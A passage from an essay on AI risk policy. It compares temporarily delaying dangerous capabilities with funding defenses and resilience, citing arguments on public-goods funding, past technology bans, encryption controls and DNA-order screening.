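People also misjudge which technologies are protective. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, claimed it would make war impossible. Soviet censors in the 1960s saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they let him publish it, and American engineers used it to design a stealth bomber. Defensive systems can be dangerous too. Nielsen notes that many analysts feared Ronald Reagan's proposed missile defense would make an American first strike more likely, because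 the United States would have less to fear from retaliation.

Sandberg accepts that such forecasts often fail, but thinks they are easier when the danger follows from a technology's basic purpose or when the technology improves gradually. For example, engineers know that large quantum computers could break most current encryption, so they are already introducing replacements. The objection is also much weaker against deploying defenses that already work, such as patches and call-back rules, because nobody has to predict whether they will be useful.

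Delay can also favor less careful rivals. Buterin argues that whoever keeps advancing in secret will get ahead. Delay usually needs everyone to cooperate, while a defensive project needs only one willing funder. Suppose ten developers decide independently, and each has a 90% chance of holding back a dangerous model. The chance that all ten hold back is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If ten funders each independently have just a 10% chance of paying for a useful defense, the chance that at least one pays is about 65%. But this also makes misguided projects more likely to start, because one overconfident funder is enough.

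Some delays can still be useful. Nielsen compares imperfect bans to the locks on a house, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Sandberg reviewed past bans and concluded that they tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can enforce the decision. It still takes large facilities to train a frontier model, but not to copy an open-weight one.

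A defense may have no willing funder even when it is clearly worth its cost. Suppose repairing a shared piece of software costs $100,000 and saves each of 10,000 companies $50. The total benefit is $500,000, but no single company would pay more than $50. Far-UVC trials have the same problem.

Buterin has worked on several ways to fund such *public goods*, including *quadratic funding*, which matches individual donations and gives extra weight to projects with many donors. Critics found that it could become a popularity contest, leaving out obscure software that many programs need. In his newer proposal, *deep funding*, jurors compare small groups of projects, and AI models extend their judgments to the rest. This could help divide a budget sensibly, but somebody still has to provide the money. Governments can do that through taxes. Liability would instead make companies pay for harm to others,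 though a small hospital might be unable to afford either better security or the damages.

### Resilience or extraordinary controls

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to put resilience ahead of what they call extraordinary controls on AI. They consider a control more extraordinary if it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. A government order that stopped companies from releasing capable models could do all three, and defenders and other honest users would lose access too.

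They also doubt that such controls would last. If rivals and open-weight models are only months behind, a government would have to impose ever wider restrictions to keep a capability scarce, perhaps including licenses for new models. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, but court rulings and executive action eventually reversed those controls, and encryption became essential for online banking and shopping.

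Kapoor and Narayanan would instead strengthen many possible targets. They would pay security experts to find flaws in schools, hospitals and power grids, and improve checks on DNA orders and dangerous materials. These measures would still help if an attacker used a stolen or foreign model. They admit that the transition could be painful, as it was when early worms spread across the internet, and that the US government has been bad at the ordinary lawmaking and coordination that resilience requires.

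Given that admission, critics can reply that some windows may be too short for ordinary policy. The White House's new DNA screening rules, for example, came 15 months late, while open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in the UK institute's cyber tests. Toner, who prefers adaptation to long-term restrictions, concedes that adaptation might fail if several dangerous capabilities arrived together. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave almost no time to adapt.

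Despite this dispute, both sides see some value in temporary delay. Toner supports limited efforts to postpone wide access. Kapoor and Narayanan think well-designed voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time. They are right that a few months can't replace resilience, but in the invented example a two-month delay prevented about 11 successful attacks because the defense was already spreading.

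Stronger controls are easiest to justify when an attack could kill huge numbers of people, a defense is on its way, and the restriction can be enforced in practice. Biology may meet the first two conditions. Limits on access to AI models are hard to enforce once the weights are public, but a biological attacker still needs physical materials. Mandatory screening by DNA suppliers is therefore easier to enforce than a permanent ban on capable models, and most scientists could keep using AI.
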